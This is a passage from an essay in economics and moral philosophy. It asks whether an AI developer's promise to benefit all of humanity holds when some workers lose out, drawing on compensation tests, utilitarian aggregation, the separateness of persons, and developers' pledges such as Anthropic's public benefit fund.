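All of this evidence concerns groups. Nobody can observe how a particular furniture worker's life would have gone without Chinese imports, so nobody can be sure whether those imports left him worse off. His factory might have closed anyway. Researchers instead compare many exposed workers with many similar unexposed ones, which gives a good estimate of the average effect but not of the effect on him.

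The data also cover only part of each worker's life. Autor and colleagues follow workers for 19 years, longer than most studies, and cite earlier research which found that exposed workers had lower lifetime earnings. But earnings don't measure cheaper goods, health, family or the other things that make a life go well. The young workers in the ADP records are in their first years of employment, and some may find better careers than the ones they missed.

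If the average welfare of a fixed group falls, at least one member must be worse off, even if we don't know who. Real income fell in 82 commuting zones even under the largest estimate of the benefit from lower prices. These zones come close to meeting that condition, though income isn't welfare and a few residents moved in or out. For AI and jobs, nobody has established even that someone is worse off, because the 19% gap is a difference in employment whose cause is uncertain.

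A developer might challenge its critics to name one person whom AI has left worse off over a whole lifetime. The critics couldn't prove this about anyone still living, because that person's lifetime isn't over. For the same reason, the developer couldn't prove that any particular living person had gained.

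## If the winners could compensate the losers, has everyone benefited?

A developer could admit that AI will leave some people worse off and still argue that everyone can benefit, because the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and remain better off themselves. Economists call this potential compensation. They took up the idea in 1939, after many of them had lost confidence in adding up people's welfare.

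### A test that needs no common scale

The British economist Arthur Pigou and his followers defended progressive taxes by arguing that a pound does more good for a poor man than for a rich one. As Murray Rothbard recounts in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Lionel Robbins pointed out that this argument compares one person's satisfaction with another's. Robbins thought such comparisons were ethical judgments. If so, economists as such could hardly recommend anything, since almost every policy hurts somebody.

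The test case was Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had restricted grain imports. Repeal made bread cheaper and lowered landlords' rents. According to the encyclopedia entry *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the community's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only if one treated everyone affected as equal in some sense. Nicholas Kaldor replied the next year that this comparison was unnecessary. If repeal raised the country's real income, the government could tax the people who gained, repay the landlords in full, and still leave those who gained better off than before. Kaldor's test is whether a change makes such compensation possible.

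Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, built a general theory on this reply. He compared an economist judging a whole society to someone taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. The economist could substitute a thermometer of his own, but Hicks called that "the way of the prophet and the social reformer". He could also combine the readings, but he would have to weight them, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer equal weights to any others.

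Hicks therefore began with changes that benefit some people and harm nobody, which he called permitted reorganisations. Few real reforms qualify, because a price change always helps one side of a market and hurts the other. So he widened the term to cover any change that would allow the winners to compensate the losers and still leave a net advantage, even if the compensation was never paid and some people did lose.

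Textbooks also name the reverse of Kaldor's test after Hicks. A change passes this test if the losers couldn't pay the winners enough to give it up.

### Policy A with and without the payment

Policy A, under which nine people gain 5 each and the tenth loses 20, passes both tests if the units are money. The nine gain 45 between them, more than enough to cover the tenth person's loss. The tenth would offer at most 20 to stop the policy, and the nine wouldn't accept less than 45. If each winner paid 2.5, the tenth person would receive 22.5, and all ten would end up 2.5 better off.

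| | Each of the nine | The tenth person |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A, no payment | +5 | −20 |
| Policy A, each winner pays 2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Policy B | +2 | +2 |

With the payment, all ten are better off under A than under B, so a developer that chose B out of concern for the tenth person would leave her half a unit worse off. This is a good argument for pursuing the largest total first and sharing it afterwards, and someone who holds the each-person reading should accept it.

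Without the payment, she is worse off by 20. The nine could have compensated her, but that doesn't help her, just as a debtor with plenty of money in the bank still has debts until he pays them.

Compensating the tenth person also has a cost. Hicks noted that almost any kind of compensation, such as a change in taxes, will itself affect production, and that economists must count this effect before approving a reform. In the example, A can still beat B for everyone if each of the nine winners gives up a little under 3 and the tenth person receives a little over 22. The winners can therefore pay at most 27 in total, so A no longer beats B for everyone if administration and reduced effort use up more than about 19% of the money. If these losses exceed about 56%, the payment can't even restore the tenth person to where she started. Somebody also has to identify the people who lost out, which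 is hard when a young applicant can't tell whether AI is the reason she didn't get a job.

Treating the units as money also assumes that money can make up for the loss. It could plausibly do so for a translator's lost income, but if a chatbot contributed to someone's suicide, no payment can compensate that person.

Hicks didn't think winners should always compensate losers. He called whether they should a question of distribution, on which people's interests conflict and no principle could satisfy everyone. But he regretted that reformers had usually pushed changes through without compensation, so that economic progress had left "a roll of victims" and given sound policies a bad name. In a footnote, he considered the "hard-boiled" view that people should have allowed for such risks. He thought this view had some merit and was probably decisive for inventions.

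AI is an invention, so by that standard the translator may have no claim. Yet someone who trained as a translator in 2005 could hardly have planned for ChatGPT. Even if she has no claim as a matter of economic justice, she can appeal to OpenAI's promise that its technology will benefit all of humanity. Most of the people on Hicks's roll had no such promise to appeal to. The inventors of the power loom, for example, made none to the handloom weavers.

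### A change and its undoing can both pass

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found that the compensation test is flawed because a change and its reversal can both pass it.

Suppose Ann and Bob live on bread and cheese. To each of them, a loaf or a cheese on its own is worth 1 point, and a loaf and a cheese together are worth 4. The points only show which bundles each person prefers, so nobody has to compare Ann's points with Bob's. Under plan X, Ann has four loaves and Bob has two cheeses. Under plan Y, Ann has two loaves and Bob has four cheeses.

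| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 4 | 2 |
| Plan Y | 2 | 4 |
| Plan Y, if Bob gives Ann a cheese | 5 | 3 |
| Plan X, if Ann gives Bob a loaf | 3 | 5 |

Bob is the winner in a move from X to Y. He could give Ann one cheese, and both would be better off than under X, so the move passes Kaldor's test. Ann is the winner in a move back to X. She could give Bob one loaf, and both would be better off than under Y, so that move passes too. By this test, each of X and Y is therefore an improvement on the other.

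This happens because the test compares every possible way of sharing the new goods with only one way of sharing the old ones. Neither X nor Y gives anybody both bread and cheese, so each plan looks worse than the other does after a sensible swap. Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and the change back fails. That removes contradictions between two options, but William Gorman showed in 1955 that with more options, the stricter test can still approve a series of changes that ends where it began.

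The reversal can't occur with policy A, where everything is in one currency whose value doesn't depend on who holds it. It is more of a worry when a change is large enough to alter what people produce and what things are worth, as the arrival of AGI presumably would be. A developer might correctly show that the winners from AGI could compensate the losers, while its critics correctly show that the people who would gain from going without AGI could compensate everybody else.

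### Sen's dilemma

Amartya Sen's more basic objection is that the compensation test is either redundant or unconvincing. If the winners do compensate the losers, everyone has gained, and this is clear without asking whether the winners could have paid. If they don't, the losers are still worse off, and the fact that the winners could have paid gives them no reason to accept the loss.

Kaldor's test has some use, because a government has to know whether it can afford to compensate people before it decides whether to do so. Hicks also wanted economists to judge a reform and a scheme of compensation side by side. But a developer builds AI, while only governments can tax everyone who gains from it. If AGI passes Kaldor's test and no government compensates the losers, the developer has only made it possible for everyone to benefit, whereas OpenAI's mission is to "ensure" that they do.

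### Do gains and losses even out?

Hicks had already suggested a reason for losers to accept changes without payment. He argued in 1941 that if a community always made changes whose gains exceeded their losses, and no others, almost everyone would probably end up better off eventually than under some other rule. The translator loses when AI takes over translation, but she gains when it makes legal advice cheaper and speeds up the search for new drugs. Harold Hotelling, an American economist, had similarly argued in 1938 that if the benefits of public works fell roughly at random, most people would gain from the programme as a whole.

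This is a much better argument than potential compensation alone, because it concerns what actually happens to people. Polinsky's *Probabilistic Compensation Criteria* (1972) turned it into a theory of repeated changes with uncertain winners. He proposed a "quasi-Paretian" criterion, which roughly replaces the requirement that everybody gain with one that everybody be very likely to gain.

How well this works depends on the number of decisions and on whether the same people keep losing. Suppose that each decision gives a person a gain of 3 with a probability of 0.8 and a loss of 8 with a probability of 0.2. On average she gains

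0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 8 = 0.8

If she loses *k* times in 100 decisions, her overall result is

3 × (100 − *k*) − 8 × *k* = 300 − 11*k*

She is therefore worse off overall if she loses 28 or more times. If the decisions are independent, so that losing once doesn't make her more likely to lose again, the chance of that is about 3.4% under the binomial distribution. The table shows the same calculation for shorter series and applies it to a world of eight billion people.

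| Independent decisions | Share of people worse off overall | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.6 billion |
| 10 | 32% | 2.6 billion |
| 25 | 22% | 1.8 billion |
| 50 | 11% | 900 million |
| 100 | 3.4% | 270 million |

After ten decisions, more people are behind than after one, because three losses outweigh seven gains and losing three times in ten isn't rare. The improvement that Hicks expected comes only later. Even after 100 decisions, about 270 million people are worse off. About two-fifths of them have lost exactly 28 times and are only 8 units down, while the average person overall is 80 up.

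Now suppose that the same fifth of humanity loses every time. After 100 decisions, those 1.6 billion people are each down by 800, while everyone else is up by 300. The average gain is still 80, so on the aggregate reading this outcome is as good as one in which nearly everyone has gained.

Most real cases lie between these two. A person gains on average only if her chance of losing each time is below 3/11, or about 27%. More decisions therefore make things worse for people with unusually high risks. Someone with a 35% chance of losing, for example, loses an average of 0.85 per decision, and after 100 decisions she is worse off more than nine times in ten.

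### Is advanced AI one decision or many?

In some ways AI looks like a long series. Companies release new systems every few weeks, and people use them for thousands of purposes, most of which don't threaten any particular person's job. Workers in each occupation sell one kind of thing and buy all the others. Illness isn't closely tied to occupation, so medical advances could reach many of the people who had lost income. A drug that added ten healthy years to most lives might leave nearly everyone better off, including the translator.

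Losses of income are less likely to be independent of one another. AI systems that can translate can usually also edit, summarise and answer customers' emails, so a translator who retrains for one of those jobs may lose it for the same reason. Losses from Chinese imports were also uneven, falling hardest on the lowest-paid factory workers. If developers build AGI as OpenAI defines it, workers would face this problem well beyond language jobs. Each time the systems improve, people who work for a living could lose income while people who live off shares in the companies gain.

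The long-run gains also have to arrive within a person's lifetime. At two such decisions a year, 100 of them take 50 years, and a translator who is 60 now won't see most of them. If the largest changes come within a decade, she faces something closer to a single decision. No developer controls the whole series, either. Hicks imagined a whole community following one rule for a long time, but a company releasing a model can't guarantee that later decisions by other companies and governments will make up for her losses from it.

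In its effects on income, advanced AI seems closer to one large decision, or a series of decisions with many of the same losers, than to a hundred independent ones. Better health and cheaper goods could outweigh the lost income for most people, but nobody has the data to say whether they will. A developer that relied on long-run gains to keep a promise to benefit everyone would be assuming a favourable outcome.

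### What developers have offered

The alternative is for the winners to pay. In 2020 O'Keefe, the OpenAI employee with the list of objectives, and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "Windfall Clause". A company that signed one would owe humanity part of its profits if those profits reached an extraordinary level, such as 1% of the world's economic output, now more than $1 trillion a year. The group meant the clause to be binding and hoped companies would sign while such profits still seemed remote. But the clause would share the money widely, without giving people harmed by AI a special claim to it, and no AI developer's profits have come near that level.

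More recent pledges don't depend on profits on that scale. When Taylor announced OpenAI's new structure in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held shares worth about $130 billion and said it would start with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. It now lists three priority programmes: life sciences, AI resilience, and support for civil society and philanthropy. These may help many people, including some who will have lost out because of AI, but none is a scheme for compensating people for their losses.

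Anthropic has come closest to mentioning a way to compensate the losers. In October it committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) raises the possibility of "direct distributions to specific populations" and gives AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem that may need bolder approaches. The company had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing those effects. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 20% of its shares, including the founders' pledges and a scheme that matches employees' donations, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

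Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes the terms from Anthropic's share prospectus. The fund has 846,840,960 shares. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports an offer price of $83, which makes them worth about $70 billion. That would replace $30,000 of lost income for about 2.3 million people for one year, or give everyone on Earth a one-time payment of a little under $9. Selling so many shares would probably lower their price.

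The board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone, provided it stays there for most of six months. This somewhat resembles Kaldor's test, since the fund can grow as the winners gain. But its size doesn't depend on anyone's losses, and the board decides whether to add anything. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, and the board also decides who gets what until it approves a governance structure for the fund. A translator who lost her living to Claude could ask for help but wouldn't be entitled to it.

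OpenAI's main proposals are for governments to carry out. Its April 2026 paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, calls for a public wealth fund that, as The Decoder describes it, would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and give every citizen a stake in the growth. The paper also proposes dividends for citizens and safety nets that expand automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), though Altman called it a starting point rather than a prescription. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI committed to working with policymakers on a plan that "contemplates" such funds and safety nets, but it named no sums.

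OpenAI has also discussed giving up some of its equity. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that President Trump would meet AI companies about a plan for Americans to own part of them, though no legal mechanism for this existed. By July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). At the June valuation of $850 billion, that stake would be worth about $42 billion, or roughly $125 for each American.

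| Offer | Amount | Who would receive it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (2020) | A share of extraordinary profits | Humanity in general | Only a company that signs |
| OpenAI Foundation (2025) | $25 billion to start | Health and AI resilience projects | A public pledge, with no individual claims |
| Anthropic's fund (2026) | 5% of shares, about $70 billion | Undecided, possibly "specific populations" | The board controls the spending |
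| OpenAI's public wealth fund (2026) | None stated | Every citizen | No, it is a policy proposal |
| OpenAI equity for the US government (2026) | 5%, about $42 billion | The American public | No, the talks were at an early stage |

A payment to every citizen is also different from compensation. If the nine winners under policy A put their entire gains of 45 into a fund that pays all ten people the same dividend, everyone receives 4.5, and the tenth person is still 15.5 worse off than before. Restoring her to 25 through equal dividends would require a flat tax of eight-ninths on what everyone has, whereas paying her directly would take 20 of the winners' 45. Safety nets are closer to compensation than dividends are, because they pay more to people who have lost their work.

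Both of OpenAI's equity proposals are also limited to the United States. The Decoder notes that the April paper focuses on the United States while saying that the solutions "must ultimately be global". Americans are about 4% of humanity, and a translator in Manila who loses her clients to ChatGPT would get nothing from an American wealth fund.

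## Does counting everyone equally honour a promise to benefit everyone?

Suppose the developer carries out policy A and nobody compensates the tenth person for her loss of 20. A utilitarian can still argue that the developer kept its promise to her, because "all" specifies whose welfare counts. The developer added up all ten people's gains and losses and gave each unit of welfare the same weight. The others' gains of 45 outweighed her loss, as they would have outweighed the same loss to anyone else.

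### Everybody to count for one

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill credited Bentham with the dictum "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". *Each Counts for One* (Muñoz, 2024) notes that the legal philosopher Gerald Postema traced the dictum to a similar sentence in Bentham's *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*, which Mill had edited, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015).

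Under the maxim, a duke's pleasure may not count for more than a dairymaid's. A developer that followed the maxim could not give extra weight to its shareholders or to people in its own country. It would have to count the losses of the translator in Manila in full, even though she would get nothing from an American wealth fund.

Adding up welfare satisfies the maxim, because the total under policy A would still be 275 if the tenth person and one of the nine swapped places.

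### Why Bentham dropped "the greatest number"

Bentham's best-known slogan, "the greatest happiness of the greatest number", sounds less inclusive than a promise to benefit everyone. He made it the measure of right and wrong in *A Fragment on Government* (1776), and Burns traces his use of it over the next half-century in *Happiness and Utility*. In August 1822 Bentham wrote that the proper end of government is the greatest happiness of all the individuals in a community, and he treated this as equivalent to the greatest happiness of the greatest number. But he explained that "of all" would do without qualification only if one person's happiness could grow without reducing anybody else's. Since any person's happiness may compete with any other's, he thought it necessary to say "the greatest number".

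OpenAI's "all of humanity" raises the same difficulty. Bentham's solution in 1822 was to stop saying "all" wherever people's interests conflict.

Seven years later, at 81, Bentham gave up "the greatest number" as well. Burns quotes the passage from Bentham (1983), Amnon Goldworth's critical edition of the manuscripts. In it, Bentham asks the reader to divide any community into a majority and a minority, and to leave the minority's feelings out of account. The result, he writes, is a loss to "the aggregate stock of the happiness of the community". On Burns's reading, Bentham thought the old formula could justify enslaving the Catholic minority in Great Britain or the Protestant minority in Ireland. He decided to call his principle simply "the greatest happiness principle".

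This was partly a concession to minorities, since the new formula brings their feelings back into the account. But the reason Bentham gives is the loss to the total. Suppose that in a community of 100 people, each master gains 2 from slavery and each slave loses 10. If 51 people enslave 49, the total changes by

51 × 2 − 49 × 10 = −388

If 90 people enslave 10, it changes by

90 × 2 − 10 × 10 = +80

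These numbers are far too favourable to slavery, and no utilitarian has to accept them. But they show that adding up happiness protects a large minority better than a small one. Bentham observed that the loss is more obvious the larger the minority is relative to the majority. The tenth person is a minority of one, so Bentham's change of formula does little for her. Goldworth argued in 1969 that Bentham cared about the distribution of happiness only as far as it affected the total, according to *A Note about Bentham on Equality and about the Greatest Happiness Principle* (1973).

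### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected to adding up different people's welfare in this way. His objection goes roughly as follows:

1. A person may sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, as when she goes to the dentist.
2. Utilitarians apply the same rule to a whole society, and accept a loss to some people for a larger gain to others.
3. At the dentist's, the person who bears the pain also gets the healthy teeth. In a society, the gain may go to somebody else.
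4. So the reason for accepting the first kind of loss doesn't carry over to the second.

Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick similarly argued that there is no social entity that makes a sacrifice for its own later good, only individual people. He added that a person whom others sacrifice gets nothing that makes up for it, though "his is the only life he has".

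If policy A made nine of one woman's next ten years better by 5 and the other worse by 20, she would probably accept it, because she would live through all ten years and come out 25 ahead. But policy A affects ten different people, and the tenth bears only the loss. The developer measured her loss in order to count it, but she received none of the 45 units of benefit that made the policy worthwhile.

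Utilitarians can reply that not all of them argue the way Rawls describes. Harsanyi's premises, for example, don't treat society as one large person. Hardly anybody thinks that uncompensated losses are always wrong. Anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the poor accepts some, and so does Rawls, whose theory puts the worst-off group first even when others lose by it. Gustafsson, in *Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation*, points out that in some choices someone suffers an uncompensated loss whichever option we take. The choice between policies A and B is one of these, since A leaves the tenth person 22 worse off than B would, and B leaves each of the other nine 3 worse off than A would.

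These replies defend utilitarianism better than they defend the developer. Someone who asks only which outcome is best can compare A and B directly, but someone who has promised to benefit people has to compare each option with how their lives would otherwise have gone. On that comparison, B leaves nobody worse off, while A leaves the tenth person worse off by 20. A finance minister who taxes the rich may be acting justly, but she would be wrong to tell each of them that the tax had made him better off.

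Nozick mainly objected to using some people for the sake of others, and that objection applies to AI only in some cases. A translator whose clients switch to a cheaper AI service has lost business to a competitor, and Nozick didn't think competition violated anyone's rights. She has a stronger claim to have been used if the developer trained the service on her translations without asking. But if the developer promised to benefit her and she is worse off, it has broken its promise, whether or not it violated her rights.

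### Do more people count for more?

The American philosopher John Taurek went further and refused to add up losses to different people. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagines having a drug that could save either one man, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Taurek thought that, other things being equal, he could choose to save either the one or the five, though most people think he should save the five. If equal concern for all six were his only motive, he would toss a coin. He reasoned that nobody would suffer the loss of five lives, since each of the five would lose only his own.

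If Taurek is right, the total gain of 45 is not a reason to choose policy A, because nine people gain 5 each and no one gains 45.

Derek Parfit replied the following year, in *Innumerate Ethics*, that we save the five because we give equal weight to saving each person: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." If he was right, a developer that treats people as equals has to give weight to how many people it helps.

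Muñoz argues that the second of Parfit's sentences doesn't follow from the first. He uses two conditions from the theory of voting:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference which voter has which preference.
- Responsiveness: if two options are tied, one voter who moves towards either of them breaks the tie.

Majority rule meets both conditions, but unanimity rule meets only the first. Under unanimity rule, one option beats another only if every voter prefers it. If one person wants a rescue team to go north and 51 want it to go south, neither option wins, and nothing changes if one of the 51 switches sides. Every voter still has equal power, because each has a veto. Muñoz compares Parfit's view to majority rule and Taurek's to unanimity rule, and concludes that both views treat people as equals.

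The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have argued that we don't really count a person if her presence makes no difference to what would otherwise be a tie. Muñoz answers that unanimity rule gives people a different power, the power to turn a defeat into a tie, and that equality alone doesn't favour either power over the other. He finds Taurek's conclusion "extreme, bordering on incredible", but doesn't think equality refutes it.

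One can apply several rules to the ten people, assuming each prefers what is best for her. Every rule in the table gives the same results if any two people swap places, so each counts them equally.

| Rule | Is A better than doing nothing? | Is B better than doing nothing? | A or B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Yes | Yes | A |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | A |
| Highest minimum | No | Yes | B |
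| Unanimity | No | Yes | Neither beats the other |

The each-person reading amounts to a unanimity rule in which the alternative is doing nothing. It counts everyone equally, as adding up total welfare does, so a developer needs a premise beyond equal counting to justify using the total.

Unanimity rule has serious faults. Muñoz mentions that it favours the status quo and lets a minority obstruct everyone else, and with eight billion voters it would block almost anything. Those are good reasons not to promise everyone a benefit, but they don't show that a developer has benefited the tenth person when it overrides her veto.

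Equal counting doesn't require a developer to spread benefits widely either. Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman imagine an officer who can get armour to an outpost with one soldier or to one with five. They think he should choose the five, because that comes closest to giving all six soldiers armour. Muñoz replies that this reasoning depends on a separate duty to share goods broadly, which someone who cares only about the total can reject while still counting each person for one. OpenAI used to state such an aim in its tax returns, in the clause about distributing benefits widely and evenly, but counting everyone equally would not commit it to that aim.

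### Valuing people separately

Even if equality doesn't require adding up people's welfare, a utilitarian can deny that doing so is disrespectful. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell develops this reply in detail in *Value Receptacles*. He imagines Connie, who has enough antivenom to save one of two poison victims. She realises that total welfare will be the same whichever she saves, and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens.

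Chappell agrees with critics of utilitarianism that Connie is making a deep moral mistake, because she ultimately cares only about total welfare and values the two victims just as contributors to it. But he thinks a utilitarian can value each person's welfare as a separate end. Such a utilitarian would be torn, because she would want each victim to live but could save only one. On this view, a larger gain to one person still outweighs a smaller loss to another, but it "does not cancel" the loss, which remains regrettable for the sake of the person who suffers it.

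Directors with these attitudes would still choose policy A, but reluctantly, for the sake of nine particular people, and they would regret what it did to the tenth. Directors of a company with eight billion beneficiaries would find these attitudes harder to hold, because nearly all of the beneficiaries are strangers to them. Chappell accepts that we cannot have a separate desire for the welfare of someone we have never heard of. He suggests that we can instead care about such people's total welfare, as a placeholder for the separate desires we would have if we knew about them.

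One of Lazar's objections in *Moral Status and Agent-Centred Options* is that Connie's supposed mistake is a straw man. He thinks total welfare is just the welfare of individuals taken together, so anyone who values the total already values each individual's welfare.

Lazar's more important objection is that the separateness of persons concerns what we ought to do, not our attitudes. Suppose the manager of a nature reserve has to cull some kangaroos so that the rest don't starve. It would be callous of her to feel no regret, but Lazar thinks she may still trade one kangaroo's welfare against another's in a way that nobody may do with people. So regretting a loss isn't enough to respect separateness. He adds that even within one life, a later benefit can justify a hardship without cancelling it, as it did when he got up at all hours to housetrain his labrador.

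Chappell answered in two blog posts. In *Constitutive Instrumentality* (2018), Chappell argues that Connie's attitude is possible and sometimes correct. Someone choosing between a massage of her left foot and one of her right, for example, usually just wants the pleasure and doesn't care which foot it comes from, but Chappell holds that it is a mistake to think of people in that way.

In *Acts, Attitudes, and the Separateness of Persons*, Chappell (2018) accepts that benefits to one person can't cancel costs to another. But he thinks the difference between cancelling a cost and outweighing it affects what we should feel, not which act is best. If the manager regrets each kangaroo's death, he says, she already recognises the kangaroos as separate individuals. He thinks only some trades within one life leave anything to regret. Someone with one painkiller can be indifferent between treating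 today's headache and a similar one tomorrow, while someone who becomes a human rights lawyer may reasonably regret the artist's life she gave up. He challenges his critics to explain why valuing people separately should limit what we may do to them.

Lazar explains this by arguing that people matter unconditionally, not only to the extent that their welfare is at stake. If we may impose a loss of 10 on Geraint whenever Gareth would gain 11, he argues, then we care about welfare and treat the two men as containers for it. Lazar concedes that utilitarians will reject this starting point. His view may also fail to protect the tenth person. It rules out imposing a loss for a marginally larger gain, but the gains under policy A are more than twice her loss, and Lazar doesn't say how large a surplus would justify imposing it.

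In *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell argues that only people who add up welfare fully respect the separateness of persons, which their opponents accuse them of ignoring. He compares Amy, who separately wants each person to flourish, with Jim, who wants only that the worst-off position be as good as possible. Jim stops caring about one person's suffering as soon as he finds somebody worse off, whereas Amy is more troubled the more people suffer.

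It's fair to say that Jim doesn't care about the rest, but the comparison doesn't support total welfare over every alternative. Someone who adds up the square roots of people's welfare also cares about each person whatever happens to the others, and she chooses policy B.

### Reaching the total without adding

Gustafsson defends the utilitarian ranking differently, by avoiding the step that Taurek and Scanlon dislike. They object to justifying a choice by comparing one person's loss with several people's combined gains. Gustafsson therefore allows himself only comparisons that never combine the welfare of more than one person. He uses four principles, which he thinks satisfy this restriction:

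- Pairwise anonymity: if two outcomes differ only in that two people have changed places, they are equally good.
- Dominance: Harsanyi's third premise, applied to outcomes in which the same people exist.
- Equal stakes, which he calls supervenience on individual stakes: if each person stands to gain or lose the same amount in one choice between two outcomes as in another, then the outcomes in the first choice are equally good exactly when those in the second are.
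- Transitivity: the ranking is consistent from one comparison to the next, as expected utility theory also requires.

His example has three people, here called Al, Bob and Cait, and five outcomes.

| Outcome | Al | Bob | Cait |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| K | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| L | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| M | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| N | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A utilitarian ranks N above J because its total is 6 rather than 4. Gustafsson gets there without the totals:

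1. L and M are equally good, because Al and Bob have simply changed places.
2. J and K are equally good too. Choosing J over K gives Al 2 more and Bob 2 less, and so does choosing L over M, so the equal-stakes principle applies.
3. K and M are equally good, because Al and Cait have changed places.
4. N is better than M, because it is better for Bob and Cait and no worse for Al.
5. J is as good as K, which is as good as M, and N is better than M. By transitivity, N is better than J.

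He never weighs Al's loss of 4 against a combined gain of 6. He proves that these principles, two of them in a weaker form, give the same rankings as total welfare for any fixed, finite population of at least two people.

The method also works for the ten people. By the reasoning in the first two steps, moving welfare from one person to another never makes an outcome better or worse. If we start with policy A and move 2.5 units from each of the nine to the tenth person, everyone has 27.5, and the outcome is exactly as good as A. That outcome is better than B, under which everyone has 27, so A is better than B.

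Many people would reject one of these steps. Gustafsson acknowledges that egalitarians will dispute the equal-stakes principle. J, in which Al has everything, is more unequal than K, whereas L and M are equally unequal, and under the principle this difference doesn't matter.

Taurek could object even earlier in the argument, to pairwise anonymity. Muñoz suggests that Taurek should call Al's loss and Bob's loss "on a par". On this view, neither loss is worse, but each is bad for a different person, so we can't substitute one for the other in later comparisons. Gustafsson himself notes that calling two such outcomes incomparable would be just as impartial as calling them equally good.

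### Did the tenth person benefit?

If Chappell and Gustafsson are right, a developer can choose policy A without treating the tenth person as a container for welfare, and can justify the choice without combining the other nine people's gains. That would answer the charge that the developer failed to respect her. But she can still complain that the developer promised to benefit her and didn't.

Chappell's account of regret supports this complaint. On that account, we regret a loss for someone's sake because it has made things worse for her. So a utilitarian who regrets policy A for the tenth person's sake, all things considered, has accepted that it left her worse off.

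People usually distinguish fair consideration from benefit. A hiring committee that reads every application with equal care treats the applicants fairly, but it doesn't give them all a job. The figures for policy A already include any benefit the tenth person gets from living in a world where powerful companies count everyone equally, because they cover everything that affects her welfare, including any comfort she takes in having a fair hearing. She is still 20 worse off.

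Gustafsson's method gives an even clearer case when applied to the ten people. If each of the nine gives 2.5 units to the tenth person under policy A, all ten end up better off than if the developer had done nothing. Anyone who ranks outcomes by total welfare must regard policy A with this payment as exactly as good as policy A without it, assuming the payment does not itself reduce total welfare. Chappell's utilitarian would be torn between the two, since each is better for somebody, but would have no more reason to choose one than the other.

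A developer that had promised to benefit all ten people would have a reason to make the payment, because it would otherwise break its promise. A utilitarian might also prefer the payment, arguing that people who see a company break its promises will stop trusting it. But that argument assumes that leaving the tenth person at 5 breaks the promise, even though the developer counted her equally.

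## Is it enough that everyone gains in prospect?

The tenth person complains about how her life turns out, but the developer may not know who she will be when it chooses policy A. If each of the ten is equally likely to lose, each gains 2.5 in prospect under A and 2 under policy B. Before anyone knew the result, the developer could truthfully tell any of the ten that A was the better choice for her.

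The same thing happens with other numbers. If *n* people are equally likely to end up in each of *n* positions, the expected welfare of each person is

*w₁* ÷ *n* + *w₂* ÷ *n* + … + *wₙ* ÷ *n* = total ÷ *n*

which is average welfare. The option with the highest total then gives every person the best available prospect. The aggregate reading no longer conflicts with a promise to each person, provided the promise is about prospects.

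### Equal chances of being anyone

John Harsanyi used equal chances to argue for average welfare in 1953, two years before he published his aggregation theorem. He thought that a person judges a society morally when she judges it as if she had an equal chance of being any of its members, with that member's circumstances and tastes. If she follows expected utility theory, she chooses the society that gives her the highest expected utility. Because her chances are equal, that is the society with the highest average utility.

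She arrives at the average because she assumes she will be somebody. If she can choose between a world of eight billion people with a welfare of 6 and a world of ten billion with a welfare of 5, she expects 6 from the first and 5 from the second. To prefer the larger population, she would have to allow for the chance of never existing. If there are ten billion people she might be, the smaller world gives her an 80% chance of a life at 6 and a 20% chance of no life. Counting no life as 0, that is worth 4.8, which is less than 5. But counting no life as 0 again relies on the disputed comparison between living and never existing.

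Rawls also imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they would be, behind what he called a veil of ignorance. He gave them no probabilities, and argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible, which favours policy B. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that someone who always guarded against the worst outcome would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash.

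There are positions between these two. According to *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, the philosopher Lara Buchak also has people choose behind a veil, but her version of utilitarianism gives people's interests different weights depending on their rank in the distribution. For example, a cautious chooser might square her chance of doing better than the worst outcome. Under policy A she is sure of at least 5 and has a 90% chance of 25 more, so she values it at

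5 + 0.9² × 25 = 25.25

That is barely better than the 25 she gets from doing nothing, and worse than the 27 she gets under policy B. Equal chances therefore lead her to choose the highest average only if she is neutral about risks to her own welfare.

A bigger difficulty for a developer is that the people behind these veils only imagine their ignorance. A translator knows that she is a translator. Harsanyi's chooser sees no difference between a policy that is certain to ruin the translator and one that picks its victim by lot, because either way the chooser has a one in ten chance of being the person who loses. This is Diamond's objection on a larger scale. Giving Ann the single dose of the drug without a coin toss leaves Bob no chance of getting it. In *Equality for Prospective People*, Voorhoeve (2021) explains that unequal prospects are unfair because "the deck is stacked against" some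 people.

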